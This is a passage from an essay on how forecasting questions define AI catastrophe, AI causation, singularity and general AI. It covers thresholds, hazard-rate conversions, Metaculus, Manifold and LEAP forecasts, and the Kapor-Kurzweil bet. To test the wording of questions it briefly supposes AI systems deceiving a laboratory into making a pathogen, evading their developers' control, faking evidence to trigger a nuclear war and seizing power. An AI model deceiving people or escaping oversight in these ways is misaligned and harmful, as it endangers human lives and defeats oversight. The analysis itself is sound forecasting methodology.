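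Adding these percentages would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped make a bioweapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks are mostly different names for the same few events, the overall chance could be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues point out that they did not ask for the overall chance.

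Even 21.5% looks high compared with LEAP's forecasts. Experts on that panel thought that if a 50-death or $100 billion event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. This implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of the 62% chance by 2050). LEAP's event should be more likely than the Delphi study's, because its death threshold is 20,000 times lower and its money threshold is the same. Some of the difference may come from who was surveyed, since Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may be more worried than most and were rating their own specialities. But the Delphi study also counted non-material harms and did not require a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) missed this distinction when it said the study defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event".

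One panellist, commenting on the category for inequality and unemployment, called the question "severely flawed". If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the study's scale. This could happen even if AI made society as a whole much better off. The panellist also asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

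I think the complaint about unemployment is right only about the wording, which is easy to fix. A question can require net job losses, or job losses from a single incident.

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Lost wages would not count toward the $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

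This definition could work almost unchanged in a question about the first serious AI disaster. It would be too low a threshold for P(doom), because an incident with 51 serious injuries would meet it.

Thresholds that can be met by either deaths or financial losses also set an exchange rate between them. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, explicitly counts each death as $10 million, while the rate is implicit in the other questions.

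| Definition | Deaths | Or damage | Implied damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| SB 53 | more than 50 (or serious injuries) | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| Manifold question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AIRO, one of its harm levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study, catastrophic level | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

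The rates differ by a factor of 20,000, so a "yes" would probably mean different things under the two definitions. A single plane crash could satisfy LEAP's definition long before any AI accident cost $100 billion. Under the Delphi definition, a large enough financial loss would probably come long before a million deaths. A question writer who cares about deaths should ask about deaths alone and cover financial losses in a separate question.

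Small differences in wording matter even when a question counts only people. LEAP takes everyone alive when a five-year period begins and asks whether over a tenth of them have died when it ends, AIRO asks about an event that kills at least 10%, and the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether the population falls by at least 10%. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and each year roughly 60 million die and about 130 million are born. Read literally, LEAP's question includes ordinary deaths, which would total some 300 million over the five years, so a disaster that killed another 520 million would be enough to reach the required 820 million. Under AIRO's wording, the disaster itself would have to kill 820 million. Under Metaculus's wording, it would have to kill nearly 1.2 billion, because normal births would offset some of the deaths.

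### Multiplying one threshold by the next

In its Ragnarök series, Metaculus asks forecasters how likely it is that a global catastrophe will happen by 2100, that AI will be the cause if one does, and that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability that AI kills at least 95% of humanity.

These forecasts change, so the figures should come from the same date. The forecast for the last step was 45% in March 2025, according to the page for Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). By 12 October it had fallen to 26%, according to the forecasts listed beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). The other figures below come from the pages for two questions by Metaculus users, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) and lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human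 population to fall below 5000* (2024).

| Metaculus question | Forecast | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 15 November |
| Humans go extinct before 2100 | 1% | 15 November |
| Extinction within 20 years, if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 | 22% | 15 November |
| AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe happens | 27% | 29 October |
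| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 29 October |
| An AI catastrophe cuts the population by at least 95%, if one happens | 26% | 12 October |
| Humans are extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2% | 12 October |

The three forecasts from 15 November are consistent with one another. Humans cannot go extinct without the population first falling below 400 million. A 1% chance of extinction and a 22% chance of extinction after such a fall therefore imply a chance of about 1/22, or 4.5%, that the fall happens. About one global catastrophe in eight would then be that severe.

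The Ragnarök chain needs figures from all three dates, which are five weeks apart. Multiplying them gives 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.26, or about 2.5%, for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people. With the March figure for the last step, the result would be 4.3%.

Other pairs of forecasts are hard to reconcile. The forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but only a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. Both can be true only if, after such a collapse, there is at least a 50% chance that some people are still alive in 2100. That would be strange to expect after AI had killed eight billion people. Similarly, if the AGI forecast is right and humans have a 2% chance of being extinct five years after AGI arrives, the chance of extinction before 2100 can be as low as 1% only if AGI has at most a 50% chance of arriving by 2095.

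Rounding could explain part of this, since a reported 1% might be 1.4% and a reported 2% might be 1.6%. Different groups also answered the questions, with about 1,700 people forecasting extinction, 140 answering the question about AGI, and 76 forecasting the fall below 5,000. Nobody had to make the answers consistent across questions. A survey can avoid the problem by asking the same people the whole chain of questions and showing them what their answers imply before they submit.

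### Converting between deadlines

To compare forecasts with different deadlines, people usually assume a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same probability each year if it has not happened already. If that yearly probability is h, the probability of the event within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

and, going the other way,

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% risk over ten years is therefore about 1.05% a year, or 23% over 25 years. The conversion is most useful when a source gives only a yearly rate. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a 2025 study that surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those rates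 come to 3% and 14%.

LEAP's forecasts imply a nearly constant yearly risk. The experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, which is about 3.9% a year and would mean a 31% chance by the end of 2035. Their answers about timing also imply 31%, because they thought that such an event, if it happened at all, was as likely to come by 2035 as later. A constant risk makes sense for accidents and cyberattacks that today's systems could already cause. It is more surprising that the forecasts for the deaths of a tenth of humanity nearly fit one too. A constant rate fitted to the experts' 2% by 2050 gives about 0.4% by 2030 and 6% by 2100, close to their actual forecasts of 0.3% and 5%.

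In forecasts from AIRO's models, the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe changes over time. The models give a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The yearly risk starts at 0.01%, averages about 0.14% for the rest of the period to 2030, doubles to about 0.29% between 2031 and 2050, and then halves. Extending the first year's rate to 2050 would give 0.24%, a twenty-fifth of the models' forecast. The forecasts presumably reflect an assumption that current AI could hardly kill 800 million people but that its successors might.

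Metaculus forecasters expected an AI catastrophe, if one happened this century, to come early. In October 2025, their median date was April 2036. If the risk were the same every year, the median would be around 2060.

The conversion is least accurate when humanity faces the danger only once. Suppose someone thinks that companies will build a superintelligence within ten years, that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that humanity will be safe afterwards if it does not. This person's probability of extinction is 10% for both the decade and the century, but assuming a constant hazard would convert the ten-year figure into 65% over a hundred years. It helps to ask people whether they imagine a recurring or one-time danger before converting their numbers.

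A five-year window also needs a rule for disasters that straddle the deadline. If a pandemic begins in 2049 and the death toll passes 10% in 2052, a question about catastrophe "by 2050" could resolve either way unless the writer specifies whether the pandemic must begin by then or the toll must pass 10% by then.

### What part AI must have played

Suppose a small group with no trained virologist uses a chatbot to design a virus, makes it in a rented laboratory and releases it, killing a billion people. Whether this catastrophe counts as caused by AI depends on the wording of the question.

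AIRO requires AI to be the "proximate cause" of the catastrophe. In law, that usually means a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it, and a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the connection. On that reading, the terrorists caused the pandemic, not the chatbot. But courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and chatbot developers have foreseen this one for years, which could support a broader reading. AIRO favours the narrow reading because it tracks human-caused epidemics separately.

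The institute describes LEAP's question as one about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". This wording excludes the terrorists' virus more clearly, but it may exclude too much. An AI system trying to kill everyone would probably have to work through people, at least at first, by paying a laboratory or deceiving its staff, and someone could argue that it had then caused the deaths only indirectly.

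Under a counterfactual test, AI counts as the cause if the disaster would not have happened without it. The Manifold question uses such a test but excludes disasters in which humans merely use AI as a tool, as they might use Photoshop. A disaster does count if people start it but AI then largely leads it. The question's creator planned to cancel the market for cases in between, which could easily include the terrorists' virus.

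| Wording | Terrorists design a virus with a chatbot's help | An AI system acting alone tricks a laboratory into making one |
|---|---|---|
| AI was the "proximate cause" | probably no | probably yes |
| "directly caused by AI" | probably no | arguable |
| would not have happened without AI | yes, if the group would otherwise have failed | yes |
| "precipitated by AI malfunction" | no, unless a failed safeguard is a malfunction | yes, if pursuing an unintended goal is a malfunction |
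| involves AI "in some important way" | yes | yes |
| AI "materially contributed" | yes | yes |

The "malfunction" wording comes from Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its forecast stood at 80% in January 2025. The loosest wording adapts Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which covered attacks before 2025 and resolved no. As programmers start using language models for nearly everything, almost any cyberattack will involve one in some important way, and a question with that wording will stop measuring anything about AI.

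The counterfactual test is closest to what most people mean by "because of AI", but it is hard to apply to a single case. In the biosecurity forecasts, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If AI causes the whole increase, four out of five such epidemics would not have happened without it. Investigators would still have to determine whether a particular epidemic was one of those. Ronald Howard's clairvoyant could not tell them either, because the clairvoyant knows everything that will happen but not necessarily what would have happened otherwise.

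The test also needs a baseline. A Delphi panellist asked whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. The formula causes deaths if the baseline is a perfect test, but it may not if the baseline is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover.

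Wars are harder still to classify. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, published its members' working notes on possible precursors of existential risk. One member put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%. The member gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence arrived in that time and a 20% chance if it didn't, which makes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40% overall. This estimate assumed that wars fought with AI would count, but the notes also record doubt about whether even wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row. Because every major army is adopting AI, the decision about which wars to count could account for most of the 40%.

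Financial losses raise the same problem. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went viral in January 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on LessWrong, asked whether that loss counted. Two of the questions in the comparison did not explicitly exclude it, including one about a disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage. The post's author thought the question writers must have meant something AI did more directly. They probably did, but a judge has to resolve the question as it is written.

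As AI spreads, a question about "AI catastrophe" differs less from one about catastrophe in general. LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's risk to AI in a world of rapid AI progress. Forecasters who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were still substantial. These two groups may disagree less about the future than about when to call AI a cause. A precise causal rule would show how much of their disagreement is about that definition.

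### What to assume about the rest of the world

LEAP asked for some forecasts on the assumption that AI would progress slowly, and again on the assumption that it would progress rapidly. In the slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were:

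| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute sums this up as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the forecast risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The fivefold figure also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. In a world where AI progresses rapidly, companies may also be racing harder and governments regulating less, and forecasters will have taken that into account. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk. Someone deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs a forecast of what would happen if a government imposed one.

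AIRO's condition is easier to measure. Its models forecast the best score any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Their median for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed the 75th-percentile score from its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone can look up the score in March 2027 and see whether the condition held. The factors of 1.42 and 12 do not conflict, because a somewhat higher benchmark score is a much milder assumption than machines that surpass the best humans at everything.

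LEAP's scenarios are vaguer, and the institute has had trouble reporting how likely they are. Its first report gave percentages that looked like probabilities for each scenario. The experts had actually estimated what share of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled each one. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the difference, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

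That 23% is not a reliable probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderately fast might expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, yet give no probability to a world in which most of them do. Medians of different questions also need not combine like one person's probabilities. Treating the figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 77% chance of slow progress gives a 1.9% risk by 2050, almost exactly the experts' own 2%, but that match doesn't justify the calculation.

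The condition made much less difference to the forecast for cybercrime, a more familiar harm. The experts expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they also saw about a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Both questions name the source of the figures that will settle them, so a judge would have to interpret only the scenario.

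### A near miss in June 2026

Precise wording can also exclude an event that most people would consider relevant. LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

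This did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who predicted forceful government action within weeks would have been right about the politics but received no credit. The institute kept to its criterion, as it had to, because changing a rule after the event would make every other forecast on the panel less trustworthy.

The criterion was too narrow because it covered blocking a model's release but not withdrawing the model a few days later. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model from the public can do either, and withdrawal may be easier because officials often learn what a model can do only after people start using it. "Restrict the release or continued availability" would have covered both. It might also have covered trivial cases, such as a regulator disabling one feature for a week, so the writer would have needed to set a minimum scope and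 duration as well. Writers can find such gaps before publishing by imagining three or four ways the headline event could happen and checking that the question would resolve as intended in each.

### "More than 10% within the next decade" as a complete question

Hubinger's statement named an outcome, AI killing all humans, and a rough deadline. A full version might read:

> Will every human being be dead by 23:59 UTC on 30 September 2036, with AI as a cause? The answer is yes only if no human is alive at that moment, on Earth or anywhere else. AI counts as a cause if (A) AI systems carried out the actions that killed most people, and no human had ordered those deaths, or (B) people set out to kill on a large scale, and used a weapon or plan whose essential parts an AI system had designed. Rivalry between people over AI does not count by itself, nor does an AI system's advice to a leader who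 was free to reject it. The forecast has no conditions, so it covers futures in which companies or governments slow AI down and futures in which they do not. The forecaster gives one probability for the whole question and one each for A and B.

The causal rule depends on what people and AI systems did, not on what would have happened without AI, so a clairvoyant could apply it. The split between A and B matters because Hubinger's stated reason was the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests most of the 10% belongs under A. The text replaces "more than 10%" with a single number because nobody can score an open-ended range in the usual way. It does not specify who would judge the answer.

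Five borderline cases show how well the wording works.

If the group with no virologist designs its virus with a chatbot, and this time nobody survives, the answer under B is yes. If the group were instead expert virologists who used AI only to translate research papers, the answer would be no, because the AI would not have designed an essential part of the weapon.

If AI systems seized power and killed almost everyone but kept 3,000 people alive on an island, a question based on Hubinger's statement would resolve no, because the statement was about all humans. Yet this is plainly the kind of disaster Hubinger fears. A companion question about the death of at least 10% of humanity would resolve yes, and the same forecaster should give it a higher probability.

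If an AI system released a pathogen in August 2036 that infected everyone, and the last person died in November, the answer would again be no, because the last death would come a few weeks after the deadline. Any other deadline could have the same problem. The question could count a death as soon as it became inevitable, but then a judge would have to decide when that was.

An AI adviser shows a president fabricated evidence of an incoming attack. The president orders a nuclear strike, and the war and the engineered plagues that follow kill everyone. The current wording doesn't settle this case. The president was formally free to reject the advice, which suggests a no resolution, but few people would call a decision free if it rested on faked satellite images. The rule needs to add that advice does count if the AI system deceived the person who acted on it. The case then resolves as yes,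 provided that the wording of A also treats deaths ordered by a deceived human as deaths that no human ordered.

If governments sign a treaty in 2029 to stop training more powerful models, and everyone is alive in 2036, the question about AI catastrophe resolves to no. That result counts against a high forecast even if the treaty is the only reason people survived. A forecaster who meant "more than 10% unless governments step in" would have to write that condition into the question, define "step in", and accept that a treaty would void the forecast.

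## Defining a singularity or a very good outcome

A very good outcome is harder to define than human extinction caused by AI. People would have to be alive, healthy, reasonably free and safe from whoever controls the AI, and all of this would have to last. No single moment would complete such a future the way the last death completes an extinction. People also disagree about which futures are good. Some would welcome a comfortable life confined to the solar system, while others would call it a catastrophe.

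The word "singularity" doesn't help much in defining a very good outcome, because it describes how fast things change and not whether anyone benefits. It has also had at least three meanings.

### What "singularity" has meant

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The world outside AI companies might look much the same for a while, so a judge would have to look inside them to find out whether an explosion had happened. The judge would ask who or what designed each new system and whether each generation arrived faster than the last.

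Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He meant a point beyond which the old models of the future stop working because minds greater than human ones are driving events. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. The obvious evidence that this had happened would be forecasters' track records. If people who used to predict next year's economy and technology well began to score no better than someone who always answers 50%, their models would have failed in roughly the way Vinge described. A world war might also make their scores that bad, so a judge would need to know why their forecasts had failed.

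In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and that humans would merge with their machines. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defined the singularity as the point where computers "change our view of what's important and change who we are". The date is exact, but even a clairvoyant would struggle to judge whether the event had happened. Smartphones have arguably met the definition already. A judge in 2045 could resolve a question that asked whether a specified number of people had computers in their brains.

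A forecast of "a singularity by 2045" could be right in Good's sense and wrong in the other two. For example, AI systems might design their own successors from 2028 while economists can still forecast growth to within a percentage point and no one merges with machines.

### Measuring explosive growth

Many researchers prefer an economic measure. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, called growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Others ask how long output takes to double. If it grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time in years is

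T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 3% a year doubles output in 23 years, and growth of 30% doubles it in 2.6. Paul Christiano defines a slow AI take-off as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of only 19% a year, so it could happen without growth ever reaching Davidson's 30% threshold.

A recovery could meet either threshold. If a war halved world output and the survivors restored it in two years, growth would average 41% a year. A question writer can rule this out by counting only output above the previous peak. A boom under the kind of AI takeover that Ryan Greenblatt described is harder to rule out.

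Growth figures could also miss a real transformation, because statisticians weight each industry by how much people spend on it. Suppose AI doubles output every year in industries that make up 10% of spending, while the other 90%, such as housing and meals cooked by people, grows at 2%. Measured growth is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2%, or 11.8%. That figure will fall if the AI-made goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. A world that had cured most diseases and gave the cures away might never come near 30% measured growth.

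### Automation, speed and long life

A question about full automation has to distinguish between work that machines could do and work that they actually do. Ordinary life might change little even if machines could do every job, because they might cost more than people or governments might forbid them to do most jobs. It is at least as likely that the world will become unrecognisable to someone from 2020 while people still want human footballers, priests and nannies, in which case a question requiring the automation of *all* work would stay open forever.

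Automating AI research is closer to Good's idea, but full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a great acceleration. If AI did 95% of the work a thousand times faster and humans did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research would run almost twenty times faster, though a question about full automation would resolve no. If AI did everything, but 60% of the original time on each project had been spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips and that wait stayed the same, research would run only 1.7 times as fast, even if all the other work took no time.

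Another approach is to measure the time between human-level and superhuman AI. By mid to late 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected 28 months between the first "weakly general" AI and the first superintelligence, with the middle half of the forecast running from about 8 months to almost ten years. A short gap would suggest an intelligence explosion, unless the measurement started late. Metaculus starts measuring when a system meets four criteria, one of which involves an old Atari game. If nobody tries to meet that criterion until superintelligence is close, the gap will be short even if AI improved slowly. A gap of fifteen years could still include the largest upheaval in history.

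Measures of health and happiness come closer to what people want, but they also have gaps. A dictatorship could keep its subjects healthy to the age of 150. A question about the first person to reach 150 also could not resolve yes for at least thirty years, even if scientists cured ageing tomorrow, because nobody alive has reached 120. Average life expectancy would respond much sooner, since statisticians calculate it from the death rates of a single year. A government or an AI system could easily raise life satisfaction scores in surveys with drugs or persuasion. The scores could also stay the same despite a huge improvement if people judge their lives against their neighbours'.

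### Asking directly about good outcomes

Surveys have mostly avoided these measures and asked people for an overall verdict. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts to suppose that machines could one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The averages across all 170 respondents were:

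| Effect on humanity | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% |
| On balance good | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% |

Only the worst outcome came with an explanation in brackets, so one respondent may have taken "extremely good" to mean a cure for cancer and another a civilisation spanning the galaxy. This makes the 18% easier to interpret than the 24%. Later surveys of AI researchers added an example at both ends of the scale.

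Metaculus instead splits the verdict into separate questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). As of 2026, its forecasters expect world output to grow by 7.4% a year, 6.5% of people to live in extreme poverty, and 40% of the US population to have a job, compared with roughly 60% now. They put the chance of extinction at 1%. Growth of 7.4% would be remarkable, but it is a quarter of Davidson's threshold, so these forecasters do not expect AGI to bring explosive growth within five years. The fall in employment could mean widespread leisure or widespread misery, depending on who gets the income. Only 35 people answered the question on growth, and only 28 answered the one on employment. Questions about output per person also need to define "person", since the forecast is $25,700 for biological humans alone but $23,800 if digital humans count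 as well.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts the possible outcomes of AI into five scenarios. If AI progress runs out of steam, the world is "AI-Fizzle". If AI has large effects but civilisation recognisably continues, the result is "Futurama" when the effects are mostly good and "AI-Dystopia" when they are mostly bad. If civilisation does not recognisably continue, the result is "Singularia", in which AI systems act like benevolent gods, or "Paperclipalypse", in which they wipe humans out. Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds for the theory of computation in 1995. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to possible answers to mathematical questions, so a proof could rule some of them out, but no proof will show whether civilisation has recognisably continued.

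Forecasters have put probabilities on Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds on both Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) closes at the end of 2049 and is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* resolves in 2150 according to the opinions of the site's moderators.

| World | Metaculus, mid-2025 | Manifold |
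|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% |

The two good worlds add up to 47% on Metaculus and 74% on Manifold. Some of the difference may come from the extra century, and some from the betting, since nobody can collect winnings after a Paperclipalypse, although the market's creator admits that both dates are too distant for anyone seeking a profit. The 16.5% that Metaculus forecasters gave Paperclipalypse by 2050 is also hard to reconcile with the site's 1% for human extinction by 2100. The 230 people who answered the Five Worlds question probably either were more worried than those who answered the extinction question or took "Paperclipalypse" to include disasters that leave survivors.

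The creator of a third version, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to resolving it. Under that rule, traders would do best to predict what other traders will think.

### Two Metaculus questions and an Atari game

Metaculus users have tried for almost seven years to define general AI by concrete tests. In January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked when a single system would meet four criteria. That August, Barnett (2020) opened a harder question about the first "general" AI.

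| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | at least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test of working out what a pronoun refers to | at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects |
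| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | 90% at the first attempt on interview-level programming problems from a set called APPS |
| Action | explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions |

Both questions require a "unified" system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy of the first question, defines this as a system integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough. If people disagree, the question's author chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote. Manifold's copy of the harder question gives the same three ways to decide.

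Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. Mollick credited OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) with passing the pronoun test, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also identifies the game as the only criterion keeping the question open.

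Someone applying the criteria strictly could dispute all three that Mollick counts as met. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 78% on Winogrande and just under 90% on the older test that inspired it, so a later model probably reached the threshold first. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, but a model trained on much of the internet may well have seen more than ten SAT exams. GPT-4.5 convinced 73% of its judges that it was human in Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's experiment, but the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were students and paid volunteers. Metaculus administrators had said they read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Mollick's count also uses three different models, while the question requires one, although newer models can surely do what the older ones did.

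Few people expected the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* to be the last obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. The game is difficult because the player scores nothing until after a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from at first. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a list of the available actions and let it play. The model correctly worked out that it should fetch the key, but it kept failing to carry out the moves.

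Programs built for exploration do better. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new method with the established Go-Explore, and each found all 24 rooms in about 60% of its runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames, which is nearly 200 hours of play at 60 frames a second, about twice the limit. Even a faster run would not have counted, because neither program could explain an SAT problem.

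The criterion also requires a system to visit every room in the first level, which even a good player doesn't need to do. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms. A system could therefore beat the level in an afternoon and still fail the test. For a system to pass, someone would have to direct a general-purpose model to visit every room, then log the hours and publish the result, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do that.

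Even then, the result might depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games with unexplained rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry notes forward, and 99.9% with a different setup. The Metaculus criterion allows "just visual inputs and standard controls" but does not specify whether a model may keep notes.

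Judging by the forecasts, the question about weakly general AI seems to have partly stopped tracking AI progress. Between late October 2025 and mid to late 2026, the Metaculus estimate for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. The estimate for weakly general AI moved only six weeks earlier, from 17 October to 3 September 2027, and the question was still open. By early December 2026, the estimate for general AI had moved earlier again, to 15 April 2030.

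Adding the expected 28 months to September 2027 puts the first superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI in the same set of forecasts. Forecasters could reasonably expect this unusual order, because the general AI question requires a system to build a toy Ferrari, and a superintelligence might not attempt that. Far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, which may also explain part of the mismatch.

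The harder question also relies on a test that contains errors. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked. A model that knew every right answer might still score below the required 75% in virology, because the answer key is sometimes wrong. Some people worry instead that the question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only seven people had traded on it. Its creator will resolve it based on whether the system that satisfies the Metaculus question feels general enough to call AGI.

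### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Kurzweil sees passing the test as a step towards the singularity, which he predicts for 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to pass it "by the end of the 2020s", showing intelligence indistinguishable from a human's.

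*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets the length of the test and how judges are chosen, which Alan Turing never specified. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person from the "middle ground" (or people appointed in their place) chooses three judges and three human competitors whom the judges do not know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each competitor and with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. Everyone may lie about their life history. The humans must have no machine enhancement, and no genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001.

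At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

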